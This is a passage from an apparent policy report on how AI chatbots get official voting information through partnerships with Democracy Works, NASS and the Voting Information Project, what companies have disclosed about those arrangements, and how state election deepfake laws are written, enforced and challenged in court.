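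## Partnerships and the supply of official voting information

In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that ChatGPT would send people with certain voting questions to CanIVote.org, the NASS website. The announcement came more than six months before five secretaries of state wrote to Elon Musk about Grok. OpenAI had arranged the referrals with NASS in advance, so no official had to catch an error first. By October 2026, the company was also putting facts gathered with election offices directly into ChatGPT's answers. Such partnerships can help voters whose conversations officials will never see, but companies have published very little about how well the partnerships work.

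### Three ways official facts reach a chatbot's user

The simplest arrangement is a referral. When someone asks Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot, a banner on Claude.ai links to TurboVote, a voter service from the nonpartisan nonprofit Democracy Works. States United recommends banners like this because they sit outside the chatbot's written answer, so they still help if the answer is wrong and stay in place if the developer changes the answer's format.

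But a banner helps only if the voter clicks it. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) cites research showing that people rarely click source links after reading an AI summary in search results. A banner is easier to notice than a source link and may get more clicks, but a voter who already has a confident answer has little reason to open another site. Anthropic also describes its banner as a feature of Claude.ai, so people who use Claude inside another company's app may not see it.

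A developer can instead have its chatbot answer voters using a data feed. Democracy Works offers one called the Elections API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one organization's software request data from another's. The chatbot's software sends the voter's address, and the feed returns the polling place and its hours in labeled fields. The chatbot then puts them into a sentence without having to determine which of several web pages is current.

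Live web search needs no agreement. When a voter asks a question, the chatbot looks for relevant pages, reads them and writes an answer. This can cover anything an election office has published, including facts that data feeds have no field for. However, the model has to run a search, choose a current page and read it correctly.

Anthropic tested how often its models search the web, using more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In a ten-state test that de la Fuente and colleagues ran two months later, Sonnet 4.6 gave complete answers to only 64% of the English questions. The two tests used different questions, but together they suggest that a model can search almost every time and still often fail to give voters a complete answer.

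Models probably give worse answers when they don't search. De la Fuente and colleagues found that when models cited no sources, which usually meant they had not searched, only a third of their answers were complete. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten of these answers were complete.

### Following a polling place that moves

If a burst pipe closes an elementary school on the Friday before an election and the county moves the polling place to the library, several things have to happen before ChatGPT can direct a voter there.

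First, county staff have to change the address in the data behind the county's polling place lookup. If they are busy and only post a photo of a notice on Facebook, voters who follow the page will know about the move, but the lookup will still show the school's address.

The change then has to reach the state. If the state's website copies county data once a night, the two sites will show different addresses until the next morning. A chatbot that searches the web in the meantime could find either one.

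Democracy Works gets polling place data through the Voting Information Project, which state and local officials, The Pew Charitable Trusts and Google created in 2008. Its staff put the data into a common format and check it, and the election office approves it before publication, according to Democracy Works' *Voting Information Project*. Updates go out as soon as someone enters them. A delay is therefore more likely to happen before that, if nobody at the county or state reports a change over a weekend and Democracy Works doesn't notice it.

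Participation is voluntary, so some offices may not be part of the system. More than 40 states take part, but the Voting Information Project counts only about 150 county offices that regularly publish data through it. Where a state can't supply everything, the project works with counties directly. Democracy Works promises that *Where to Vote* will cover all 50 states for the 2026 general election, but coverage of primaries and local elections depends on which offices take part and when they publish.

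Next, the feed has to match the voter's address to the right polling place. A new street or an unusual rural address may have no match. Google warns developers that its service, which uses the project's data, may return no information for some addresses.

Finally, ChatGPT has to recognize that the question calls for the feed, get the voter's address and copy the location correctly. If the voter doesn't give an address, ChatGPT might ask for one, link to a lookup page or rely on a web page that still lists the school.

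Small failure rates add up over five steps. If each step works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the library's address reaches the voter about 90% of the time. The real rates are unknown, but a county could learn a lot from one actual move by recording when the new address appeared on its own site, on the state's site and in ChatGPT.

Even if every step worked, a voter who asked a chatbot on Thursday, before the pipe burst, would still go to the school. The county therefore needs a sign on the school's door. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) recommends posting notices in buildings that false claims identify as polling places, and the same sign would help voters with outdated chatbot answers.

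### What companies have reported

The Voting Information Project supplied data to technology companies long before chatbots became popular. Thayer (2015), in *Helping VIP Work in the States*, described the same basic process, in which the project's staff worked with states to standardize and certify their data, then gave it to Google to publish. In the fall of 2020, people saw Google's information on how and where to vote nearly 500 million times, according to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Starting in mid-October, Google also added more than 125,000 of the project's voting locations to Google Maps.

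OpenAI reported a much smaller number for its arrangement with NASS. In the month before the 2024 election, about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org. One person could account for several of those responses, and OpenAI did not report how many people clicked the link. It also did not report how many voting questions ChatGPT received, so the share that got the referral is unknown. One million referrals would cover 83% of 1.2 million questions but only 20% of 5 million.

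The figure also does not show whether anyone voted because of the referral. To find out, OpenAI could have shown the referral to a random 90% of users who asked about voting and compared their turnout with that of the rest. But this would have meant withholding useful information from some voters and linking private conversations to voting records. Counting clicks on the referral would be much easier and raise fewer concerns.

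Anthropic's arrangement began on February 20, 2024, when Democracy Works (2024) announced that Claude would direct American users to its voting information. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) explained that the company used a pop-up offering to take users to TurboVote because it did not train its models often enough for them to give real-time election information. Anthropic brought the link back as a banner for the 2026 midterms, but neither of its announcements reported how often people saw or clicked it.

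In 2026, both companies moved from referring users elsewhere toward answering their voting questions directly. OpenAI announced in May that it would use Democracy Works' data in ChatGPT that fall. According to Democracy Works (2026), the data included polling places, ballot information and identification rules for elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people. The data could therefore omit a mayoral election in a town of 3,000, but would still cover county, state and federal races for the town's residents.

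According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the integration was live by October 20, worked across languages, and included links to official sources in its answers. OpenAI gave no figures on use or accuracy. Registration had already closed in many states by October 20. If the integration went live only shortly before the announcement, it came too late to help people in those states register, though it could still help them find a polling place.

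Anthropic was even later. On October 15, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would use Democracy Works' data and provide live results. The voting answers were due later that month, less than three weeks before the election, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that about 0.51% of the consumer conversations it sampled involved elections or voting, but this can't be converted into a number of voters without the total number of conversations.

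Google Search and Maps show data from the Voting Information Project, and Google's election plans include direct links to official resources. In June 2026, Tech Policy Press found that ordinary Google searches still left out AI-written answers on elections, while the Gemini app and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, did answer election questions. Having a polling place in Maps doesn't guarantee that Gemini will use that information.

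Other developers had announced less by then. Meta's election plans included no information about safeguards for its chatbot, Microsoft did not appear to have updated its plans since 2024, and xAI had no clear election policy. That month Meta's Muse Spark gave Arizona's primary date as August 4, although the state had moved it to July 21. A feed with the new date would have prevented this error only if Meta had used it.

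Democracy Works reported sending 13.5 million reminders for the 2026 midterms to people who had signed up for TurboVote. The total is not evidence that chatbots led them to the service, since they could have found it through a college, an employer or a friend.

### Which sources chatbots use

Independent tests offer a partial check on these arrangements. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its answers in January and February 2026. The share was 88.2% for questions about the closest polling place and 33.6% for other questions. The difference is probably because ChatGPT did not have the user's address and had to refer them to a lookup tool to find a polling place. It could answer registration questions from information it already had, and often did so without mentioning the office that could confirm the answer.

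The 39.4% figure understates how often ChatGPT sent people somewhere useful, because the researchers counted only state websites, so a link to CanIVote.org would not have counted. Of all links from ChatGPT and Google, 41.5% went to state or local government pages, nearly a quarter to nonprofits the researchers considered trustworthy, and 12.3% to Wikipedia. ChatGPT relied on Wikipedia especially heavily for questions about candidates, averaging more than five Wikipedia links per answer about a governor's race.

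Google's written summaries mentioned a state election site 55.6% of the time. After Google replaced many of the summaries with lists of links, that share fell to zero. The drop overstates the change, because a list of links has no text in which to recommend a site. The lists still averaged 1.6 to 1.9 links to state government pages, while the average number of total links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. A voter could still reach the right page, but had to pick it out of nine or ten results without any help.

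De la Fuente and colleagues looked at what models cited when they answered ordinary voting questions in June. Government pages made up 60% of the citations and civic nonprofits another 25%. Government pages made up 95% of citations from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 38% of those from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cited three times as many sources. Despite this difference, they were the two most accurate models.

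An official link is a poor guide to whether an AI answer is right. The official page may be out of date, or the model may misread a current one. A nonprofit such as Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics that Gemini often cited, may have copied the rule correctly. The official link is still useful because it lets the voter check the answer, and because the office behind it is responsible for fixing mistakes.

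Both tests took place before OpenAI's Democracy Works integration went live. De la Fuente and colleagues note that their June results may not fully reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships. Their test also bypassed those companies' consumer apps, where a banner would appear.

The October test that Gardner announced comes closer to measuring whether official data improves chatbots' answers. In it, Claude made far more errors on voting questions than ChatGPT. But the results, released on October 26, do not separate answers from before and after the ChatGPT integration, and Claude's new answers were due only later that month. Claude's high error rate is therefore evidence that it needed better data, but does not show that the data failed to help.

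Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned the test, planned to keep collecting answers through Election Day, which could show whether the feed helped. If ChatGPT's error rate fell from 10% to 4% around the launch while Microsoft Copilot's stayed near 25%, the feed would be a plausible reason. If both rates fell by half, the cause was probably something else, such as more news coverage close to the election.

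### What an election office can do alone

An election office can influence chatbots that search the web without a partnership, by improving the pages they use. AI companies find and copy web pages with programs called crawlers, which an office's security settings may block along with malicious traffic. The office can ask whoever runs its website to check. Some companies use separate crawlers for training models and for live search, so an office can admit one and not the other. Only the live search crawler helps chatbots give voters recent changes, such as a deadline that moved last week.

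The page also has to be current and easy to interpret. De la Fuente and colleagues advise officials to look for outdated pages and PDFs, and for material from earlier elections that is still online. A page that reads "Register by October 5, 2026, for the November 3, 2026, general election" is hard to misread. "Register 29 days before the election" requires the chatbot to calculate the date, and "Register by October 5" omits the year.

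In June, most models were wrong about Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature. A temporary law changed the deadline for elections from 2024 to 2026, so a chatbot that found the earlier version of the law could cite a government source and still be wrong. Arizona's election offices could help by putting the actual date, November 8, on their pages and removing the old rule. They may have to update the pages again for 2028, when the temporary law no longer applies.

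States United also suggests plain language, consistent web addresses and structured data markup, which is code that labels, for example, a date as an election deadline. Arizona State University's Mechanics of Democracy Lab's *Ready to Train the Bots* offers help with making sites that AI systems can read and cite. The Bipartisan Policy Center recommends a .gov address, which helps people tell the official site from an imitation.

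Spanish pages may need particular attention. Gardner reported that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were Spanish-language pages. Some offices may not have such pages, or the chatbots may not have cited them. An office can find out which by asking chatbots voting questions in Spanish and checking the links. Chatbots also refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, and better pages may not fix that.

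Election officials can also supply voting information through local newspapers. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations in Gardner's test, so an article explaining a new mail ballot rule could reach people who never read the newspaper. States United also recommends this approach, but says it has not tested whether more coverage leads to better answers.

None of these studies tested whether improving official pages makes chatbots more accurate, but the advice is still sensible because a clear, current page helps every visitor. However, a crawler generally can't read polling place lookup results, which appear only after someone types in an address. The office needs to provide that information through a data feed or rely on voters to click through to the lookup tool.

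### The pledges of 2024

The companies' best-known joint promise was about deepfakes. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies signed a pact to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The pact, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024), concerned content that people make to deceive voters, so a company could keep all eight of the accord's pledges while its chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong registration deadline. One of the signers was X, whose chatbot Grok gave the false answer about ballot deadlines that summer.

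A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what 27 signers had reported about their progress. Companies could report in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, on the accord's website that September, and in response to a request from the Brennan Center in December. Across all three, they addressed an average of about two thirds of the commitments.

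The reports varied in quality. Google described specific work, including election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't explain what they did about it. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were among the six companies that responded every time.

The review can't show which companies kept their promises. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so a good rating means only that a company described its work well. A company that did not reply might have done more than it reported. The accord gave outsiders no right to audit the signers and set no common measures of progress. The Brennan Center had warned about this in 2024, when it called the commitments vague and voluntary and noted that half of the companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration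 the year before.

About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, while 12 of the 27, or 44%, answered the Brennan Center. Companies may take a senator more seriously than a nonprofit, but Warner also wrote before the election, when they had more reason to look responsible. A joint request from NASS for figures on referrals might get more answers than the same request from researchers.

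Voting information would also be easier to audit than the accord's pledges, because no one knows how many deceptive images a company failed to prevent, but an auditor can check what a chatbot tells voters. The auditor can compare the deadline the chatbot gives with the official one, count how often its answers include a referral, and repeat both checks every month.

### Voluntary help that can reach millions

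The press advocacy group Free Press dismissed the accord the day it was announced, writing in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* that companies promise to protect democracy every election cycle "and then fail to fully deliver." A similar criticism applies to partnerships on voting information, because the company gets favorable news coverage when it announces one, decides what to report afterward and can end it at any time.

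Some of these arrangements have ended or changed. Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election information hub in November 2024 with data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press, but the hub was no longer active by June 2026. Google changed its election answers midway through States United's study. OpenAI's 2026 plans describe the Democracy Works feed but don't mention CanIVote.org, so it is unclear whether the arrangement with NASS continued.

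De la Fuente and colleagues also note that companies tend to set up partnerships before major national elections. Primaries, local elections and off-year elections get less attention, although their dates and rules can be harder to find. ChatGPT's integration arrived in the fall of 2026, after nearly all of that year's primaries.

The best reply to these objections is that officials have no other option that works on the same scale. Democracy Works says there are about 10,000 election jurisdictions. If each had to supply six AI developers separately, they would need about 60,000 connections. With an intermediary, each office reports once, often through its state, and the intermediary supplies all six developers. A clerk with no technical staff can then correct an address in ChatGPT, Claude and Google Maps with one update, if all three use it.

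But relying on one organization also has risks. An error in its data could appear in several chatbots at once. Voters often check one source against another, but agreement between ChatGPT and Claude would be less reassuring if both used the same feed. According to Democracy Works' *Your Official Election Information, Delivered*, state election offices review the organization's information for elections at the state level and above. Counties may therefore need to check the information on local races more closely.

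Democracy Works is also exposed to political attack. Stoll's *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*, published by the conservative news site the Daily Wire, criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for partnering with it, mainly because it had received money from George Soros's Open Society and disclosed funding from Pierre Omidyar, another liberal billionaire. It is fair to ask about funding, but funding is weak evidence that a polling place or deadline is wrong, since anyone can check these against the county's website. Both national party committees have used the Voting Information Project's tools or data, and officials from Texas, Indiana and West Virginia sit on its state advisory committee. The attack could still matter if it led a company to drop the feed or a state to stop supplying data.

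Officials have little leverage to demand better terms. They could refuse to share their data, but most of it is public, and a refusal would mainly hurt their own voters. They can ask for things a company can easily provide: the number of voting questions it receives, the share it answers with official data, the number of clicks on official links, and notice before it ends an arrangement. If a company declines, officials can make that public.

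Joining the Voting Information Project is still worthwhile for an election office because it is free and the office keeps control of its data. It would be a mistake to stop mailing notices or updating the office's own website because ChatGPT now has the information. Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi elect governors in 2027, when there is no national election to attract the AI companies' attention. Officials there could ask the companies now whether ChatGPT and Claude will still use the project's feed then.

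## State laws on AI-made election content

Unlike voluntary partnerships with companies, state laws can bind people who don't want to cooperate. Thirty-one states have passed laws on election deepfakes, and violators can be fined or, in some states, imprisoned. Nearly all of these laws apply to the people who make or spread deepfakes. They impose few or no requirements on AI developers, and they don't cover a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline.

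### Bans and labels

California and Texas passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019, and most of the other states with such laws passed theirs in 2024 or later, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with these laws. Of those, 28 required a disclosure of AI use, and the other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited certain deepfakes even with a disclosure. Courts have permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, leaving 29 in effect in August, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

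Other lists differ slightly. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts Oregon as a fourth state with a ban, but a Montana Legislature memo describes Oregon's law as a disclaimer rule. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) lists California among the states with bans. The categories overlap because a law against unlabeled deepfakes can be described as either a ban with an exception for labeled content or a labeling rule with a penalty.

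The two designs can lead to opposite results for the same video. Suppose a campaign uses AI to show its opponent confessing to taking a bribe. In Louisiana, the campaign can run the video if it adds a clear warning that it used AI, and the warning doesn't have to say that the confession is false. In Maryland, a label does not make the video lawful, but prosecutors must prove that the campaign acted knowingly or recklessly, and that it harmed or meant to harm a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define harm, and misleading voters about a candidate may not count as harm.

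Most laws with a time limit apply for the 90 days before an election. In 2026, that period began on August 5. Texas's ban covers only the last 30 days, so it began on October 4, while Maryland's applies all year.

Many of these laws protect candidates better than they protect the voting process. Louisiana's label rule covers ads that falsely depict candidates, but not candidates for federal office. But according to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Gardner and Cleland, 2026), election officials now worry more about fake evidence of fraud than about fake candidate ads. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting during California's June primary. A fake video of unnamed workers throwing away ballots could do real damage without depicting any candidate.

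Gardner and Cleland also argue that laws aimed at AI tend to become outdated. A narrow definition of AI lets people make the same deceptive content with a different tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. Maryland's and Minnesota's laws also cover other digital tools, which partly avoids the first problem. Minnesota's law reduces the risk of covering ordinary editing by applying only to content so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it.

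### Whom the laws bind

Minnesota's ban applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake, or agrees to, if they should know it is fake and intend to hurt a candidate or influence the election. It can cover a voter who reposts a video as well as the person who made it. Other rules apply specifically to campaigns. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to label ads that they generate or substantially alter with AI, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The state's main court case concerned two other laws.

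Most state laws exempt platforms and news organizations, MultiState found. California tried to make platforms remove deepfakes, and a federal judge blocked that law.

The typical state law holds the person who publishes deceptive AI-made election material responsible, not the company whose tool made it. Colorado requires an ad's metadata, the information stored inside the file, to show which tool made the deepfake and when, but the company that built the tool has no duty to refuse requests for deepfakes or add the label. When the Brennan Center tested AI tools in 2026, every one produced at least some deceptive election material.

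States can write laws for developers, and some have done so on other subjects. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect in August 2026, requires disclosures on AI-generated images whether or not they concern an election. Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The developer xAI sued to block the ban five days before it took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and the company appealed.

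That ruling doesn't show that a similar law on election content would survive. The judge did not decide the case on free speech grounds, and courts protect political speech especially strongly. A tool required to block false images of a governor might also block a cartoon of one.

None of these types of law fits a chatbot's mistake. Minnesota's law covers a realistic depiction of something a person did not say or do, spread by someone who intends to affect an election. A text answer with the wrong deadline doesn't depict a person, and the chatbot's developer probably didn't intend to affect an election. A legislature would need a different kind of law to deal with such errors, such as one requiring chatbots to refer voters to an official source. That requirement would have to stay within the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech.

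### What election officials may do

Whether an election official can act on a complaint varies from state to state, and so do the penalties:

| State and rule | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, ban | State election administrator, through a court; prosecutors | $5,000 and five years in prison |
| Oregon, label | Secretary of state, through a court | $10,000 |
| Louisiana, label on ads | District attorneys | $2,000 and two years in prison |
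| Louisiana, notice on calls with AI voices | State board of ethics | $2,500, or $5,000 for later violations |
| Texas, ban | Prosecutors | $4,000 and one year in jail |

Maryland gives its election officials the clearest role. The state's top election administrator must publicly correct false information about voting procedures, results or rights when there are credible reports of it. The administrator can also ask a court to order the information removed, a power that took effect on June 1, 2026. But the administrator can't seek such an order against an online service for hosting someone else's post. If the person who posted it is anonymous or abroad, the order may have little effect.

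The board's authority is also limited to the time, place and manner of an election, its results, and voting rights, a board spokesperson said in WCBM's *SUN* (2026), a Baltimore Sun article republished by the radio station. The board forwards other complaints to the state prosecutor. This division is sensible because election officials can check a date against the law but have no special knowledge of whether a candidate took a bribe.

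Oregon's secretary of state can ask a court to stop an unlabeled ad, and the court can impose a civil penalty. In Colorado, people can file a complaint with the secretary of state, and a candidate shown in a deepfake can also sue. A dispute over a deepfake ad of state senator Cathy Kipp reached court there in October 2026. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) describes the case as precedent-setting.

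Louisiana and Texas rely mainly on prosecutors to enforce their bans and label rules for ads. Election officials there can pass on evidence and correct false claims, but they must persuade someone else to bring a case. Montana relies on its Commissioner of Political Practices, who handles campaign complaints and is separate from the secretary of state. A secretary running for office therefore does not have to judge an opponent's ads.

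Giving election offices more power could also give them work they don't have time for. Kuckuk (2025), an elections specialist at NCSL, told Vermont legislators that it was unclear what administrative work these laws would require. An office that must investigate every complaint about an altered photograph will have less time to correct false information about polling places.

Some election officials abroad have more direct powers. Under amendments passed in 2023, British Columbia's chief electoral officer can order a platform to remove certain false election information and fine a company that refuses. Maryland's administrator has to persuade a judge first and can't pursue the platform. A state that copied British Columbia's rule would face legal obstacles under both the First Amendment and Section 230.

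### Why California's two laws fell

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a commentator who posts as Mr Reagan, published a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Kohls labeled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that label. Governor Gavin Newsom called Musk's post misleading, and that September California enacted two laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued almost immediately. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X later also sued.

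California's AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who shared materially deceptive AI content about elections. Satirists could still post deepfakes if they labeled them. Judge John Mendez blocked enforcement in October 2024 and ruled for the challengers on August 29, 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to do so. The law also both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). A required label can ruin a parody that depends on the audience working out the joke.

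California's AB 2655 required certain platforms to remove materially deceptive content about candidates, election officials and elected officers. U.S. District Judge John Mendez ruled against the law on August 5, 2025, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) states that the law "violates and is preempted by Section 230." The ruling protects only X and Rumble, according to Courthouse News. Other platforms could make the same argument.

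A legislature that wants to try again could answer the First Amendment objection with a narrower law, perhaps one limited to false voting dates and places. Narrowing a law like AB 2655 would not be enough, because Section 230 would still bar the state from requiring platforms to remove users' posts, however clearly false they were. Only Congress can change that, unless a higher court interprets Section 230 differently.

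California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Secretary of State Shirley Weber is one of the defendants in the case. In March, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting the challengers. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Why Minnesota's ban is still standing

Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, though no court has found it constitutional. The legislature passed it in May 2023 and expanded it in 2024. State or local candidates who violate it can now lose their nomination or office.

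Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for the law, challenged it in September 2024. Attorney General Keith Ellison defended it with declarations from two experts, who concluded that free speech was not enough to counter deepfakes. One declaration cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded that declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

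In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to block Minnesota's election deepfake law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. The court found that Kohls lacked standing because his labeled parodies weren't deepfakes under the law, since a reasonable person wouldn't take them for real recordings. Kohls also argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he had no evidence that the law had deterred anyone.

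Franson did have standing, because she had shared Musk's unlabeled post. But she had waited sixteen months to sue, and the court held that this delay was enough reason to deny an emergency order. It declined to say whether the ban violates the First Amendment, which the lower court can still decide.

X sued separately in 2025. That December, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that the company lacked standing to argue that Section 230 overrides the law, according to FindLaw. X's First Amendment claim remained. In September 2026, Ellison asked the court to dismiss X's revised case, arguing that it had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

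Rarely enforcing a law can make it easier for a state to keep, because challengers struggle to show that they are at risk. But rare enforcement also suggests that platforms have little to fear from the law. If Minnesota ever prosecutes someone, the defendant can raise the First Amendment directly.

### Label rules reach the courts

A label rule looks easier to defend than a ban because the ad still runs and viewers get more information. In early 2026, the R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favors limited government, noted that most states' disclosure rules had not yet faced a legal challenge. Some were untested only because they were new. Montana's rule has since been challenged.

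A political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, whose office opened an investigation and gave the committee a deadline to respond. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. Gallus later said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters found that the plaintiffs still had reason to fear enforcement, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

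On September 16, Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee and Bartel while the case continued. The law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Watters held that it restricted speech based on content and viewpoint, so the state had to satisfy the strictest First Amendment test. The judge found that protecting elections was a compelling interest but that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

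The order covers only the two challengers, so everyone else in Montana still had to follow the law during the midterm campaign. Courts could still uphold other label rules. A rule that applied equally to flattering and hostile ads would at least avoid treating one viewpoint worse than the other.

Still, label rules no longer look legally safe. NCSL classifies California, Hawaii and Montana as disclosure states, and courts have ruled against deepfake laws in all three. The three states with bans still have their laws, but this doesn't show that bans are safer, since Minnesota won on standing and delay, and Maryland's ban is only months old. Donald Tobin, an election law professor at the University of Maryland, told the Sun that he expects legal challenges to test the Maryland law's requirement of intent to harm.

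A law limited to false voting information would probably have the best chance in court, especially if it punished only deliberate deception. The state can prove that Election Day is November 3 without judging anyone's politics. The law wouldn't need to mention AI, and it would apply equally to a cloned voice, a typed message and a printed flyer. It wouldn't cover a fabricated confession attributed to a candidate, but restricting that kind of content also raises the hardest First Amendment problem.

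### What the enforcement record shows

Enforcement seems to have been rare. Just before the midterms, Maryland officials had received five complaints under the new law and found one violation, a campaign ad with the wrong date for Election Day. Election officials are best placed to judge this kind of error, although it is unclear whether AI was involved.

Other complaints were harder to resolve. Weeks after the law took effect, Ed Hale, a former Republican candidate for governor, posted an AI-generated photograph of a primary opponent hugging Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat. A spokesperson for Moore said the post was reported to the elections board. During the fall campaign, Moore's lawyers reported an ad that they said falsely suggested he opposed a redistricting measure. The board did not answer the Sun's questions about the status of either complaint, and a decision after the election would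 come too late to inform voters.

AI can also produce misleading election content by accident. In another Maryland case, a restaurant owned by Spencer Jones, a candidate for office in Anne Arundel County, posted an altered newspaper front page that called Jones the incumbent. Jones, who had never held the seat, said an ad agency had used AI to sharpen a photograph of the real page and that the software had added the claim. Jones apologized and published a corrected version the next day. Maryland's ban requires at least recklessness, so it may not cover such a mistake, and the quick correction was more useful here than a prosecution would have been.

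Montana's three complaints led to a court order against the state, and the result of Colorado's case over the Kipp ad is unclear. Candidates have also turned to private lawyers instead of officials. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes a legal demand sent to Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican. None of these reports describes a fine or a conviction under an election deepfake law.

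A low number of cases could mean that the laws deter people from publishing fakes, or that fakes go unreported. R Street Institute called the deterrent effect nearly impossible to measure because most of the laws were so new.

Data on political ads give some reason for doubt. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. But the count includes harmless uses of AI and ads that no state law covered, so it doesn't measure how many advertisers broke the law.

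The penalties may also be too small to deter a well-funded campaign. The 164 ads cost nearly $80 million, an average of about $490,000 each. Maryland's maximum fine of $5,000 would add about 1% to that average. Candace Turitto, who directs an applied politics program at the University of Maryland, told the Sun that a campaign might consider the attention from a misleading ad worth the fine. Maryland's possible prison sentence should worry campaigns more, but only if they think a prosecutor will seek one.

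Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often AI ads carry labels in states with and without disclosure laws. Suppose 60% of AI ads about state candidates carried labels where the law required them, and 25% did elsewhere. The laws would be a plausible reason for the gap, particularly if it appeared only after they took effect. Louisiana's label rule doesn't cover ads for federal office, so those ads would be a useful comparison within the same state.

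### Federal attempts to override state laws

State deepfake laws could also become unenforceable if the federal government overrides state rules on AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a larger bill, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would leave some state rules in place, including those on child safety and state governments' own use of AI. The list did not include election laws, although the order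 left room for additions, so state officials can't be sure that their deepfake laws would be exempt.

Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* reported that the administration and some Republicans in Congress were still seeking to override state AI laws when Maryland's governor signed the state's ban on election deepfakes in May 2026. The Justice Department later supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make nude images, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). But private plaintiffs, not the federal government, brought the cases against election deepfake laws in California, Minnesota and Montana.

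Congress had not set a national standard for election deepfakes by August 2026. Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push for one in 2027 if they won control of the chamber. A federal law could protect candidates whom some state laws leave out, such as those running for Congress in Louisiana. It could also replace stronger state rules with weaker ones, depending on how Congress wrote it.

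## Investigations and lawsuits

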